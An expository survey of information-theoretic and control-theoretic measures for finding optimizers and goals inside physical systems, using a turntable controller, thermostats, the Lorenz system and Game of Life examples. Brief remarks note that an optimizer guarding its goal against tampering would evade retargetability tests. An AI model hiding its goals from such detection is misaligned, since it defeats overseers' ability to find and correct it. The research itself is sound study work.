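Without a definition of goal-directedness, integration can't distinguish steering from recording. In the four-state example, the goal in the controller's memory and the table's final position form an entity that scores 2 bits if there is no eruption. The entity made up of the goal and its printout in the drawer also scores 2 bits, although the controller never reads the printout.

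## Measures based on entropy and convergence

Biehl's definition of entities doesn't include outcomes, so it can't distinguish steering from recording. An alternative family of measures is based on outcomes. An optimizer brings many possible starting states to few possible end states, so it should be detectable by this narrowing. In the heated house, for example, the hall ends up at 20 degrees after both mild and freezing nights.

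### Optimization power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the best-known measure of this kind in *Optimization* (2008). One ranks all possible outcomes by preference, then asks what share of them are at least as good as the outcome that occurred:

OP = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good / number of all outcomes).

Reaching the second best of eight outcomes takes −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits of optimization power, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others, one can replace the fraction with the probability of doing at least as well without the optimizer, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) does.

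Suppose the controller's goal in the four-state example is state 2, and all other outcomes rank equally. Without a controller, the table ends up in state 2 with probability 0.2475, so getting it there takes 2.01 bits.

This figure depends on a preference ordering. If every outcome except ash is equally good, the same event scores only 0.01 bits. If ash is the best outcome, an eruption scores 6.64 bits and the volcano looks like a powerful optimizer. The same general problem arises with the rock whose goal is to roll down the hill, and *Defining optimization* lists it among the difficult cases. Dovetail doesn't think it is a serious challenge, but expects a good definition to deal with it.

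Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) treats a system's preference as a hypothesis to be tested. An observer uses part of the evidence to guess what the system wants and how powerful it is, and the guess must then predict the rest of the evidence well enough to justify the added complexity. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is a shorter description than "it wants to land heads". The chess computer Deep Blue passes, because an opponent could predict that it would win much more easily than which moves it would make. By contrast, nobody can predict where billiard balls will stop without following every collision. The measure is therefore close to Armstrong's criterion, since a goal is worth assuming only if knowing it improves the forecast.

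A high score is also not always evidence of an optimizer. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines knowing in advance that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome that scores 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though it would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. Choosing the default distribution is also difficult. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argues that finding the correct default distribution is basically the entire problem.

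Even with the ordering and the default settled, optimization power measures an outcome without identifying what caused it. The hall at 20 degrees gets the same score whether the thermostat or the caretaker is responsible.

### Basins and targets

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as a whole physical system that tends to evolve from anywhere in a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way. This definition drops the assumption that there is a separate optimizer.

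One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next step starts to correct the error, and the program still ends with the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed its data this way.

The basin is finite, though. With the step size in Flint's code, the program recovers if someone changes the guess to 10. If they change it to −1, it settles on −1.414, which is an equally good minimum but the wrong root. If they change it to 100, each correction overshoots by more than the last and the program never recovers. Flint says that all basins are finite, and that a system pushed outside its basin "dies".

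A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system by this definition, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and does so again after a push. The same is true of a tree, which grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling and can sprout again after being cut down at the base. A satellite isn't an optimizing system, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't one either, since the set of states it maintains is no smaller than the set it starts from, and it doesn't bring back a drop that has escaped.

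A reviewer of the post objects that the clause about disturbances is redundant. A disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin can't change where it ends up, because the basin is by definition the set of states that lead to the target. Without the clause, the definition describes an ordinary mathematical attractor, as Flint largely acknowledges.

The sizes of the basin and the target also depend on how one describes the system. A computer that clears a gigabyte of memory at startup reduces about eight billion bits of possible variation to a single state. By this measure, it narrows the future far more than a thermostat does, although clearing memory is a trivial task. Someone has to choose which variables to count, as well as how finely to describe them, as in the ash cloud example.

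### Telling the engine from the object

Flint grades optimizing systems in three ways. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly one can separate the engine, the part that optimizes, from the object it optimizes. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can make the system optimize for a different target.

| System | What it can recover from | Separate engine | Smallest change that moves the target |
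|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Changes in the ball's position or speed | None | Reshaping the valley |
| Ball in a valley with a robot that wants it at the bottom | The same, and barriers on the slope | The robot | A few cells of the robot's memory |
| Tree | Loss of branches or even the trunk | None | The DNA in all of its cells |

Robustness is a property of the whole system, so it can't be used to locate the optimizer within it. Duality helps because one can test it part by part. The robot's surroundings can change a great deal without affecting the outcome, but flipping one bit of critical code may leave the robot inert. A searcher could therefore disturb each region in turn and look for places where tiny changes prevent the outcome.

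This test counts some parts that aren't optimizers. In an example Flint takes from Filan, a person trying to make money would fail without a working liver, but it would be absurd to call the liver an optimizer of the person's income. Flint replies that there is often no answer to which part is "doing" the optimizing, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The test can also miss the engine of optimization, such as an AI that runs on many servers and keeps working when one fails.

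Retargetability is more selective. Damage to the liver can stop someone from earning money, but no small change to it would make them pursue a chess title with the same skill. A small change to the robot's memory, which has a location in the time slice, can make the robot carry the ball uphill instead of down.

The place where a small change moves the target isn't always where the goal is stored. One can make the heated house settle at 22 degrees by turning the dial, or by tampering with the thermometer so that it reads two degrees low. Weakening the heater doesn't change the temperature the house settles at, because the thermostat runs the heater for longer. A search for places where small changes move the target would therefore find the sensor as well as the set point, and miss the heater.

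*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) formalizes two of Flint's ideas for the Game of Life. A pattern of cells is robust for a property within a set of surroundings if it brings about that property in all of them. For example, an eater, which absorbs gliders that run into it, is robust for the property "the board is empty except for this pattern" when the surroundings contain gliders coming from a suitable direction. A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal within the same set of surroundings. For example, a glider gun, which emits a stream of gliders, can be rotated to fire into any chosen quarter of the board.

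The definitions don't specify what counts as a small change. Rotating a gun alters many cells but takes only a few words to describe. They also assume that the pattern has already been separated from its surroundings, so a searcher would have to test candidate patterns one by one. According to the post, duality and retargetability are hard to tell apart, and robustness and retargetability may conflict. Changing the input of a computer built inside the Game of Life can give it a different goal, so a stray glider that hits the input can also divert it.

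### Where the lost uncertainty goes

Physics sets a limit on all measures of convergence. The microscopic laws are reversible, so two different states of a closed system never evolve into the same state. Taken as a whole, a complete physical description never narrows at all. As Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, explains, an optimizer can reduce the entropy of only part of the world, and it can do so in three ways:

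1. It can release waste heat into the surroundings.
2. It can measure the part and store the result, so that the uncertainty moves into its own memory.
3. It can use information that it already shares with the part to erase the part's copy, which adds no entropy anywhere.

The controller in the four-state example can work in the third way. Suppose it has a fixed goal and has recorded the table's position. The table and the record hold the same 2 bits, so their joint entropy is 2 bits. After the controller turns the table to the goal, the table's position has an entropy of 0 and the record still holds 2 bits, so the total is unchanged. The controller's memory is then the only record of the table's original position.

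A searcher can also start from a part of the world that has lost all trace of its earlier state and look for the region that now holds the missing information. That region could be the optimizer's memory, but it could also be soil warmed by a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. *Optimizers to define or not to define* helps to exclude the soil by requiring that an optimizer share information with whatever it optimizes and that its effect on the world depend on that information. The soil meets only the first requirement.

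Choosing which part of the system to measure is again a matter of preference. In Yudkowsky's example, the fate of the world depends on a switch that may be in either of two positions. Forcing it into the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, but that uncertainty must move elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. The switch counts as optimized only because people care about its position and not about the photon.

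### Freezing a region

A measure called Op puts a number on the earlier idea of holding each part of a system fixed to see whether disturbances get through, and it needs neither a preference ordering nor a default world. It starts with one actual history of a system. One changes an earlier variable n very slightly and follows the effect on a later variable m, first with region A free to respond, and then with A frozen at the values it had in the original history. The ratio of the two effects is

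Comp(A; n, m) = (∂m/∂n with A free) / (∂m/∂n with A frozen),

and the score is

Op(A; n, m) = −log |Comp(A; n, m)|.

The logarithm is natural, so Op is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If A halves the effect of the change, Comp is 0.5 and Op is 0.69. Op is negative if A amplifies the change and 0 if A makes no difference, as when A is a region that is never affected by the change and so can't respond to it.

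A simulated thermostat has a target of 25 degrees. At each step, it measures the gap between the room temperature and the target, and the temperature then moves toward the target by 1% of the measured gap. A small change to the starting temperature never fades if the thermostat is frozen. If the thermostat is free to respond, the change shrinks to about 1/25,000 of its original size in 1,000 steps, so Op is about 10. Doubling the thermostat's strength roughly doubles Op.

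A more realistic thermostat heats or cools the room by at most p degrees per unit of time, and eases off within a narrow band around the target. When it warms a freezing house, Op is 0 until the room reaches that band, because the heater is running at full power and would do the same in the slightly nudged room.

One can correct for this by integrating 1 − Comp over a range of starting temperatures, which gives the amount of variation the thermostat has removed. For starts between 5 and 45 degrees and a horizon of 10 units of time, the integral is 19.961 at full power (p = 1) and 9.980 at half power. Halving the width of the band at full power changes it only to 19.611. The full-power value is close to 20 because the thermostat can move the room up to 10 degrees from either direction, which narrows the 40-degree range of starting temperatures to about 20 degrees.

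The measure behaves less neatly on the Lorenz system, a well-known set of three equations:

da/dt = σ(b − a), db/dt = a(ρ − c) − b, dc/dt = ab − βc,

with σ = 10 and β = 8/3. When ρ is 0.8, all three variables settle at zero wherever they start, so this is an optimizing system by Flint's definition. But if one nudges b and treats the values of a as the region, Op is negative for the later values of both b and c. Near the resting point, a nudge to b fades at a rate of 1 per unit of time if a is frozen. If a is free, b pushes it up, a pushes b up in turn, and the nudge fades at a rate of only about 0.18. The future narrows, but a is slowing the process down. This makes Op more useful for locating optimizers than a test for convergence alone, which would give every part of the system equal credit.

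After a nudge to c, the free and frozen effects on c briefly have opposite signs, so Comp is negative and has no real logarithm. The formula above avoids this by taking the absolute value, but the score then ignores the direction of the remaining disturbance. A region that removes half of a disturbance gets the same score as one that overcorrects and leaves a disturbance half as large in the opposite direction.

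When ρ is 28, the Lorenz system is chaotic. Small nudges grow enormously and Op fluctuates wildly, though it tends to become negative, which makes sense for variables that spread one another out. The score still seems to be well defined, since shrinking the nudge from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ gives mostly the same curve. But someone looking for a thermostat inside a weather system would have to distinguish its score from a lot of noise.

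### The freezing test on the four-state example

The turntable has only four positions, so one can replace the derivatives with the chance that turning the matter beforehand changes the future. With the original controller, this chance is 0 if the action is free and 0.99 if it is frozen, so Comp is 0 and Op is infinite. The matter has no effect whether the goal is free or frozen, so freezing the goal gives 0/0, which is undefined. A slightly unreliable controller avoids both problems, so suppose the motor jams 10% of the time and leaves the table where it was.

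| Region | Bits about the future | Effect of the matter, region free | Effect of the matter, region frozen | Op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1.48 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0 |
| Printout of goal | 1.48 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0 |
| Action | 0 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 2.3 |
| Volcano | 0.081 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0 |

Value of information identifies an optimizer's goal, which is informative but doesn't respond to disturbances. The freezing test identifies the same optimizer's action, which responds to disturbances but isn't informative on its own. The freezing test also excludes the printout and the volcano.

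This measure also shows whether the motor compensates for the table's starting position or the other way round, which causal strength left open. The matter's starting position is set before the action and can't respond to it, so changing the action gives the same result whether that position is frozen or free. The matter therefore scores 0, which means that the motor compensates for the starting position.

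Freezing one region at a time can still miss an optimizer. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* criticises definitions that count a system as optimizing for a goal if the goal would be achieved less well with the system absent or scrambled. Filan adapts a thought experiment that philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if they couldn't have done otherwise. A version for the heated house would have a caretaker who watches the thermostat and takes over only if it stops responding. Freezing the thermostat then makes almost no difference because the caretaker steps in, and freezing the caretaker makes no difference because the thermostat is working. Each scores about 0, and the temperature control is detected only when both are frozen.

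### Why success lowers the value of information

Convergence and value of information can give opposite verdicts on the same optimizer. A region's mutual information with the future is H(F) − H(F|X), and since H(F|X) can't be negative,

I(X;F) ≤ H(F).

The information a region provides about the future cannot exceed the uncertainty about it. If an optimizer always reaches one known target, no uncertainty remains, so no region can provide any information.

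For a forecaster who already knows that the reliable controller's goal is state 2, only the volcano's 0.081 bits are left. Without a volcano, every region in the slice, including the whole slice, would score 0. The controller's optimization power is still 2.01 bits, because Yudkowsky's measure compares the outcome with what would have happened without a controller.

The conflict develops gradually as the forecaster becomes more certain of the goal, even though the controller stays the same. If the forecaster considers all four goals equally likely, the goal is worth 1.98 bits. If the forecaster is 90% sure that the goal is state 2 and divides the rest equally among the other three, its worth falls to 0.62 bits, and at 99% it falls to 0.096 bits. Above about 99.2%, the volcano ranks first.

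Information about an optimizer regains some value when the forecaster is unsure whether the optimizer exists. If the forecaster knows that any controller would aim for state 2, but thinks there is only an even chance that one is connected, learning whether one is connected is worth 0.54 bits, compared with zero when the goal was unknown.

Retargetability goes further towards reconciling the two approaches. For a system with a goal G,

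H(F) = I(G;F) + H(F|G).

In the original four-state example, this is 2.061 = 1.98 + 0.081. Convergence means that H(F|G) is small, so the future is nearly certain once the goal is fixed. High value of information means that I(G;F) is large, so different goals lead to different futures. A retargetable optimizer can satisfy both conditions because it reaches a narrow target that could have been any of several. A ball in a fixed valley satisfies only the first, because it always ends up at the bottom and has no internal setting that could have sent it elsewhere.

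Retargetability also matters when the goal is already known. Reading the goal then has no value, but setting it to each of the four states in turn still sends the table to four different places, so its effective information stays at 1.98 bits. A judge that can flip a few bits can therefore still find the controller when a judge that can only read the slice gains nothing from it.

The reconciliation is only partial, since it fails for trees and other optimizers that no small change can redirect. An optimizer that guarded its goal against tampering would be harder to find this way for the same reason. Some very simple objects also pass the test. A funnel with a swivelling spout guides marbles from anywhere above it into one cup, and a light touch on the spout sends them all into another. Dovetail accepts that attractors are optimizers, if rather boring ones, and looks for the interesting cases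 among agents. Flint's reviewer proposes that learning sets agents apart. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas the funnel works only where marbles fall downwards.

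## Measures from control theory

To cope with unforeseen circumstances, an optimizer has to vary its effects and fit them to what it finds. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, offers measures of both abilities. The first is the range of outcomes a region could bring about, and the second is how much the region must sense to bring about a particular outcome.

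### What a region could bring about

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, describes it as the ability to act on the environment and perceive the changes through the sensors. It is the channel capacity from an agent's possible actions A to its later sensor reading S:

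empowerment = max I(A;S),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing A. In telecommunications, channel capacity is the most information a line can carry per use when the sender picks the best mix of messages. Here the agent is both sender and receiver, and the world is the line.

A robot on a walled five-by-five grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put at each step, and its sensors report which cell it is in. Nothing is random, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it could reach.

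| Starting cell | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
| Middle of an edge | 4 cells, 2 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |

If the sensors reported only the column, the robot in the centre could tell apart just five results after two steps, so its empowerment would drop to 2.32 bits, although it could still reach the same places.

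Empowerment measures potential, so these figures are the same for a robot that heads for a charger, one that wanders at random and one that hasn't moved for a week. Capdepuy uses empowerment mainly as a drive for simulated agents, which build complex structures and sometimes coordinate when they seek high empowerment. The measure is less helpful for locating optimizers, because a parked bulldozer with a camera may well have more empowerment than a mouse looking for food.

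Someone also has to specify the actions and sensors beforehand. Given only a physical description, we could call an eruption the volcano's action and the ash on a nearby windowsill its sensor reading, which would give the volcano an empowerment of 1 bit.

In the four-state example, let the motor's turn be the action and the table's final position the sensor reading. The motor's empowerment, like its information flow, is then 0 as long as the starting position is unknown. According to Capdepuy, information about the environment can raise empowerment in two ways: by helping an agent recognise the effects of its actions, and by letting it adapt its actions to the circumstances. In this example, either one alone raises the motor's empowerment to 1.98 bits.

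Empowerment has a counterpart, plasticity, which is the information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions. An agent's empowerment is its environment's plasticity, and vice versa. This version of empowerment measures the information that flows under the agent's actual behaviour. Empowerment and plasticity together can't exceed the information the actions could carry, so more of one leaves less room for the other. One turn of the table can carry 2 bits. If the goal is equally likely to be any of the four states, plasticity is 0 and empowerment is 2 bits. If the goal never changes and there is no volcano, the controller uses both bits to respond to the starting position, so plasticity is 2 bits and empowerment is 0. A perfect regulator with a single fixed goal therefore has zero empowerment by this measure.

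### What it has to sense

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compare controllers that act blindly with controllers that act on what they measure. Engineers call the blind kind open-loop, like a sprinkler on a timer, and the other kind closed-loop, like a thermostat. If X is the system's initial state and C the controller's action, the entropy that a closed-loop controller can remove from the system satisfies

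ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C),

where ΔH(open) is the most that any open-loop controller could remove. Beyond what a blind controller could achieve, n bits of information buy at most n bits of extra order.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by the same two researchers, proves this again. To see why it holds, we can group the occasions on which the controller acted by the action it took. Within each group the action is fixed, as it would be for a blind controller, so it can't have reduced the uncertainty by more than ΔH(open). The remaining reduction comes from the grouping, which accounts for I(X;C). Because each group has its own distribution of starting states, ΔH(open) has to be the maximum over all possible starting distributions, not just the actual one.

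In the four-state example, a given turn of the motor only rearranges the table's positions, so ΔH(open) is 0. Cancelling the 2 bits of uncertainty about E therefore requires at least 2 bits of information about E. A controller that could sense only whether the table lay along the north–south or the east–west line would have 1 bit and leave at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the future. But if the motor could instead release a spring that pulled the table to north from any position, a controller could remove both bits without any information about E. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* compares this to ear plugs, which muffle sound without any information about it. Noise-cancelling headphones have to measure the incoming sound to produce its inverse.

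An observer who doesn't know the goal can easily miss the controller's information. Over many runs with random goals, a half turn is equally likely from every starting position, so the action appears unrelated to the position. The observer can detect the 2 bits only by comparing runs with the same goal.

The theorem also implies that if something removes more entropy than a blind controller could, its actions must carry information about the system at least equal to the excess. An observer could therefore infer from a system's behaviour alone that it contains a sensing controller. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates the idea with a game. A computer picks a random string of five bits, and a player enters a string of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable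 as possible.

| Bits of the string the player can see | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 4.85 |
| 4 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 0 |

Seeing the fifth bit adds 2.83 bits to the amount removed, so the limit applies to the total and not to each additional observation. The inference can also underestimate the player's information. A blind player can remove 1 bit with the most favourable starting distribution, so someone who saw a player remove 2.17 bits could conclude only that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information about the string, when the player actually had 4. Information also does not guarantee control, since a player who sees all five bits but always enters the opposite string removes nothing.

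Sometimes the bound doesn't help, because entropy treats reliable failure as equal to reliable success. In an example from *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026), rain is as likely as not, and an agent has to go out properly equipped for the weather. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. An agent that always stays at home leaves none, because it is certain to fail, and it needs no information about the weather. The post therefore measures how far the outcome is from a goal distribution, and proves a similar bound with a correction term. By this measure, the best agent without information about the weather does no better than a coin flip, so the successful agent must have some. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg had already extended the original bound to other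 kinds of cost.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider how much an agent's strategy reveals about its environment. The environment has n states and m actions, and an observer starts out knowing nothing about where each action leads. By symmetry, each of the mⁿ possible strategies is equally likely to be the best, so learning which is best gives n log₂ m bits about how the environment works. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits. An optimizer's strategy can therefore be worth learning for what it reveals about the environment, even to someone who doesn't care what the optimizer will do.

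### A small key to a large lock

In *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock*, John Wentworth conjectured that observing N more bits lets a system perform at most N more bits of optimization. The conjecture resembles Touchette and Lloyd's limit but uses a different measure of optimization. Suppose someone gives the system a random goal and lets it act. The number of bits of optimization is the most information an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome.

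The conjecture is false. Suppose a channel can carry a message of a million bits, but outputs 0 unless the sender also supplies the right 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess succeeds about once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so each attempt conveys about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who has seen the password can convey the full million bits.

Touchette and Lloyd's limit still holds because it concerns the removal of entropy, and here there is almost none to remove. The output is nearly always 0 without the password but could be any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ messages with it, so the password makes the future less certain for an onlooker who doesn't know the goal. Wentworth's quantity is closer to empowerment, or to the I(G;F) that is high for a retargetable optimizer. On the turntable without a volcano, observing E is worth 2 bits by either measure, so the two are easy to confuse.

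The forum post *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) argues that a password is powerful only because the world already contains the lock. It models the world as a string of bits that changes by reversible rules, such as "swap these two bits if those two match". A single matching bit can trigger any number of swaps, but only someone who knows the rules can exploit this. Written out in full, such a rule takes four addresses for every bit it moves, so the knowledge always exceeds the optimization. In practice, though, a short description may cover many regular rules, and a thief can use a stolen bank password without knowing the bank's source code. Not knowing some of the rules also limits how far ahead a planner can keep control, because the unknown operations gradually scramble the bits it relies on, and the number still under control decays exponentially.

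This is awkward for Armstrong's criterion. A judge that can send only a short message could hardly do better than to send a 50-bit password to a large enough lock, and the region it located might be a slip of paper in a desk with the password written on it.

### Where to push a network

Control theory also has methods for choosing where to intervene. In 2011 Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási applied one of them, structural controllability, to large networks. In their model, each node changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the states of the nodes feeding into it. A network is controllable if outside signals can take it from any state to any other in a finite time, and the nodes that need a signal of their own are its driver nodes. Testing for structural controllability requires only knowing which nodes influence which, and the result holds for almost all strengths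 of influence.

To find the driver nodes, one selects as many links as possible such that no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Fast algorithms can do this even for very large networks. The driver nodes are those where no selected link ends. If there are none, a single signal is enough to control the network. For example, if a hub feeds four other nodes, only one of its links can be selected, so the network has four driver nodes: the hub and three of the others. A signal applied only to the hub moves the other four together, so it can't set them independently.

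Liu and colleagues found that driver nodes tend not to be hubs, in both real and model networks. Sparse networks with links distributed very unevenly among nodes needed the most driver nodes, while dense networks with evenly distributed links needed few.

The heated house shows why a driver node doesn't have to contain an optimizer. The weather affects the room's temperature, and the room, thermostat and heater form a loop in which each affects the next. One can select three links, ending at the room, the thermostat and the heater, so the only driver node is the weather. In the linear model, at least, someone who controlled the weather could in principle steer the other three into any combination of states, although the weather isn't optimizing anything. A thermostat that senses its surroundings always has an incoming link, which makes it less likely to be a driver node.

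The count also depends on how one draws the network. If every node's state depends partly on its own past, as a room's temperature does, one can select a link from each node to itself. A single signal is then enough for any network, though it may have to enter in several places. Controllability guarantees only that the network can reach a state. Getting there may take a great deal of energy, and the network may stay there only briefly.

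### Effects that survive a long journey

None of these measures distinguishes near effects from distant ones. Optimization at a distance does, by representing the world as a network of causes and effects in which two parts are far apart if many layers lie between them, such as the days between sending out invitations and holding the party. This answers the rock example mentioned at the start, because a rock in the corner leaves the rest of the room mostly unchanged, whatever goal one assigns to it.

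Most information is lost as it passes through the layers, so distant parts of the world affect one another only through a fairly small summary, made up of the information that each layer passes on almost perfectly. Air molecules constantly hit a person's skin and hair, but little about these collisions except temperature and pressure matters further away. One can therefore define an agent's actions and observations as the contents of the summary and ignore the individual collisions. It also matters less whether a driver's boundary is her skin or the body of the car, because much the same summary crosses both. The goal of the controller that kept correcting random knocks to the turntable was lasting information of this kind.

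Dynamic programming, a method of planning backwards from the end, seems to undermine the distinction. If an agent maximises a utility u that depends on some distant X, one can work back through the layers and assign each action the value

u′(a) = E[u(X) | do(a)].

An agent that maximises u′ cares only about its own actions, yet it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises the original utility function over distant outcomes. However, while any goal about distant outcomes can be translated into one about the agent's own actions, the reverse isn't always possible. A rock, for example, has a utility function over its own movements that doesn't correspond to any goal elsewhere. Every distant optimizer is therefore also a nearby one, but this hardly matters, since almost anything counts as a nearby optimizer. This answers the objection, though it still has to be shown in general that some systems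 optimize at a distance and others don't.

Incompetent agents are harder to identify. An agent that pursues a distant goal badly may have no reliable effect on it, so an observer who doesn't understand the agent's workings could mistake it for something aimless. Distinguishing a poorly understood animal that blunders about from a dangerous agent that isn't yet competent is harder than distinguishing a rock from a human, and distance does not help.

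### What a controller keeps constant

*Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) argues that the Watt governor of a steam engine, the textbook example of a controller, matches the supply of steam to the demand, and that it holds this relationship constant. Two balls on hinged arms spin with the engine. As it speeds up they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and as it slows down they drop and open it. The usual account is that the governor keeps the engine's speed constant under different workloads. But at a truly constant speed the arms would never move, so the valve could never let in more steam for a heavier load. The engine instead settles at a slightly different speed for each workload. People often look for a controller by looking for a quantity that stays the same, and Weinberger argues that this misunderstands even the governor.

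The governor is a proportional controller, so its response is proportional to its error. Suppose a heater's output is proportional to how far the room is below 20 degrees, and each degree of shortfall adds nine times as much heat as the house loses per degree of difference between inside and outside. The room then settles at 18 degrees when it is 0 outside, and at 17 when it is −10. An integral controller, such as a car's cruise control, also adds up its past errors and keeps adjusting until the error is gone. Kennaway's zero-correlation controller was of this type. Weinberger argues that an integral controller has to keep track of its target internally, whereas nothing inside the governor corresponds to a desired speed.

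Only one of the two kinds of controller contains a goal that can be found in the time slice, although both resist disturbances. The angle of the governor's arms indicates the workload, but a searcher who expected every regulator to store a target would not find one there.

Weinberger also objects to equating control with intervention. If someone held the engine's speed fixed from outside, the arms would stay at one angle and the steam would no longer follow the workload, so the intervention would destroy the control. A bathtub with the tap running is similar. Widening the drain increases the outflow a minute later, but the water level then falls until, ten minutes later, the outflow again equals the inflow. Whether the drain influences the outflow therefore depends on the time horizon. If a second water source holds the depth fixed, the outflow no longer has to match the flow from the tap.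 Freezing parts of a system to find its controller can therefore mislead, because freezing the regulated quantity produces a different system, in which the controller may have nothing to regulate.

### A single score for the whole loop

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose one number for sensing, acting and outcome together. If S is the state a system acts on, A its action and S′ the next state, its bi-predictability is

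P = I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

They prove that P cannot exceed ½ and claim that agency lowers it. A simulated double pendulum scored about 0.48, and simulated running robots trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.33. They define an asymmetry, H(S′|S,A) − H(S,A|S′), which compares how hard it is to predict the outcome from its causes with how hard it is to infer the causes from the outcome. The asymmetry was about 0 for the pendulum and −0.56 for the robots. Their test for agency requires a non-zero asymmetry and a choice of actions that affect the outcome.

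This doesn't work as a way to recognise optimizers. The proof shows only that P cannot exceed ½, and a system with actions can reach that limit. For example, if S and A are independent coin flips and S′ records both, P is 2/(1 + 1 + 2) = ½. The asymmetry simplifies to H(S′) − H(S,A). In a steady state, where S′ is as uncertain as S, that equals −H(A|S), so it only measures again whether the system has a choice of actions. It is 0 for any steady system without actions, including both a pendulum and a pair of dice.

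The estimation method may also partly explain the pendulum's high score. Hafez and colleagues sorted each of the pendulum's four variables into 16 bins, which gives 65,536 possible states, and estimated probabilities from windows of 300 steps. Random numbers spread evenly over that many states would rarely repeat within a window, so each would seem to predict the next one perfectly, and they would also score almost ½.

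On the turntable without a volcano, a controller with a random goal scores 2/6, or about 0.33, with an asymmetry of −2. A motor that turns the table at random gets the same scores. If the controller always has the same goal, P is 0, and so is every region's mutual information with the future.

Bi-predictability did better as an alarm. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the running robots, for example by adding noise to their sensors or increasing gravity by 10%. An alarm based on P, the asymmetry and its two components detected 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for one based on the robots' reward, though it used four signals instead of one. It was also faster, with a median delay of 42 windows instead of 184. But such an alarm monitors an agent whose sensors and actions someone has already identified.

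## What information is worth to the system that holds it

In Armstrong's criterion, a judge outside the system benefits from knowing about a region. One can also start with the information a region has about its surroundings and ask how much worse off the region would be without it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, work this out for any physical system. They define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. They call the rest, which is only statistical correlation, syntactic.

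Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a definition of semantic information that doesn't depend on a system's history, and theirs covers a newly built robot or a rock as well as things that evolved. A biologist might instead say that a small black spot in a frog's visual field means a fly because frogs that snapped at such spots ate well and left more offspring, but this explanation works only for things that evolved. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition also doesn't require anyone to list the system's sensors and actions first, as empowerment does.

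### Scrambling and comparing

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the world into a system X and an environment Y. Choose a horizon τ and a probability distribution over their joint starting states.
2. Let the world run to the horizon and measure the system's viability, meaning how well it has kept itself in existence.
3. Return to the start and scramble the correlations by replacing p(x,y) with p(x)p(y). Each state of the system and each state of the environment is as common as before, but they now occur in random pairs.
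4. Run the same dynamics again and compare the two viabilities.

Viability here is the negative entropy of the system's state at the horizon, so the viability value of information is

ΔV = H(X at τ, scrambled) − H(X at τ, unscrambled).

Entropy is used because very few arrangements of an organism's atoms are alive. For the bacterium *E. coli*, one estimate is about one in 2⁴⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. If a system could be in any of a huge number of states, it probably isn't in one of the few viable ones. Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify any state of a system but only 10 to specify a viable one. If the system's entropy is 91 bits, its chance of being viable is at most about 10%. However, low entropy doesn't guarantee survival. A mammoth frozen in permafrost has kept much of its order, and a human who reliably turned into a rhinoceros would also have low entropy.

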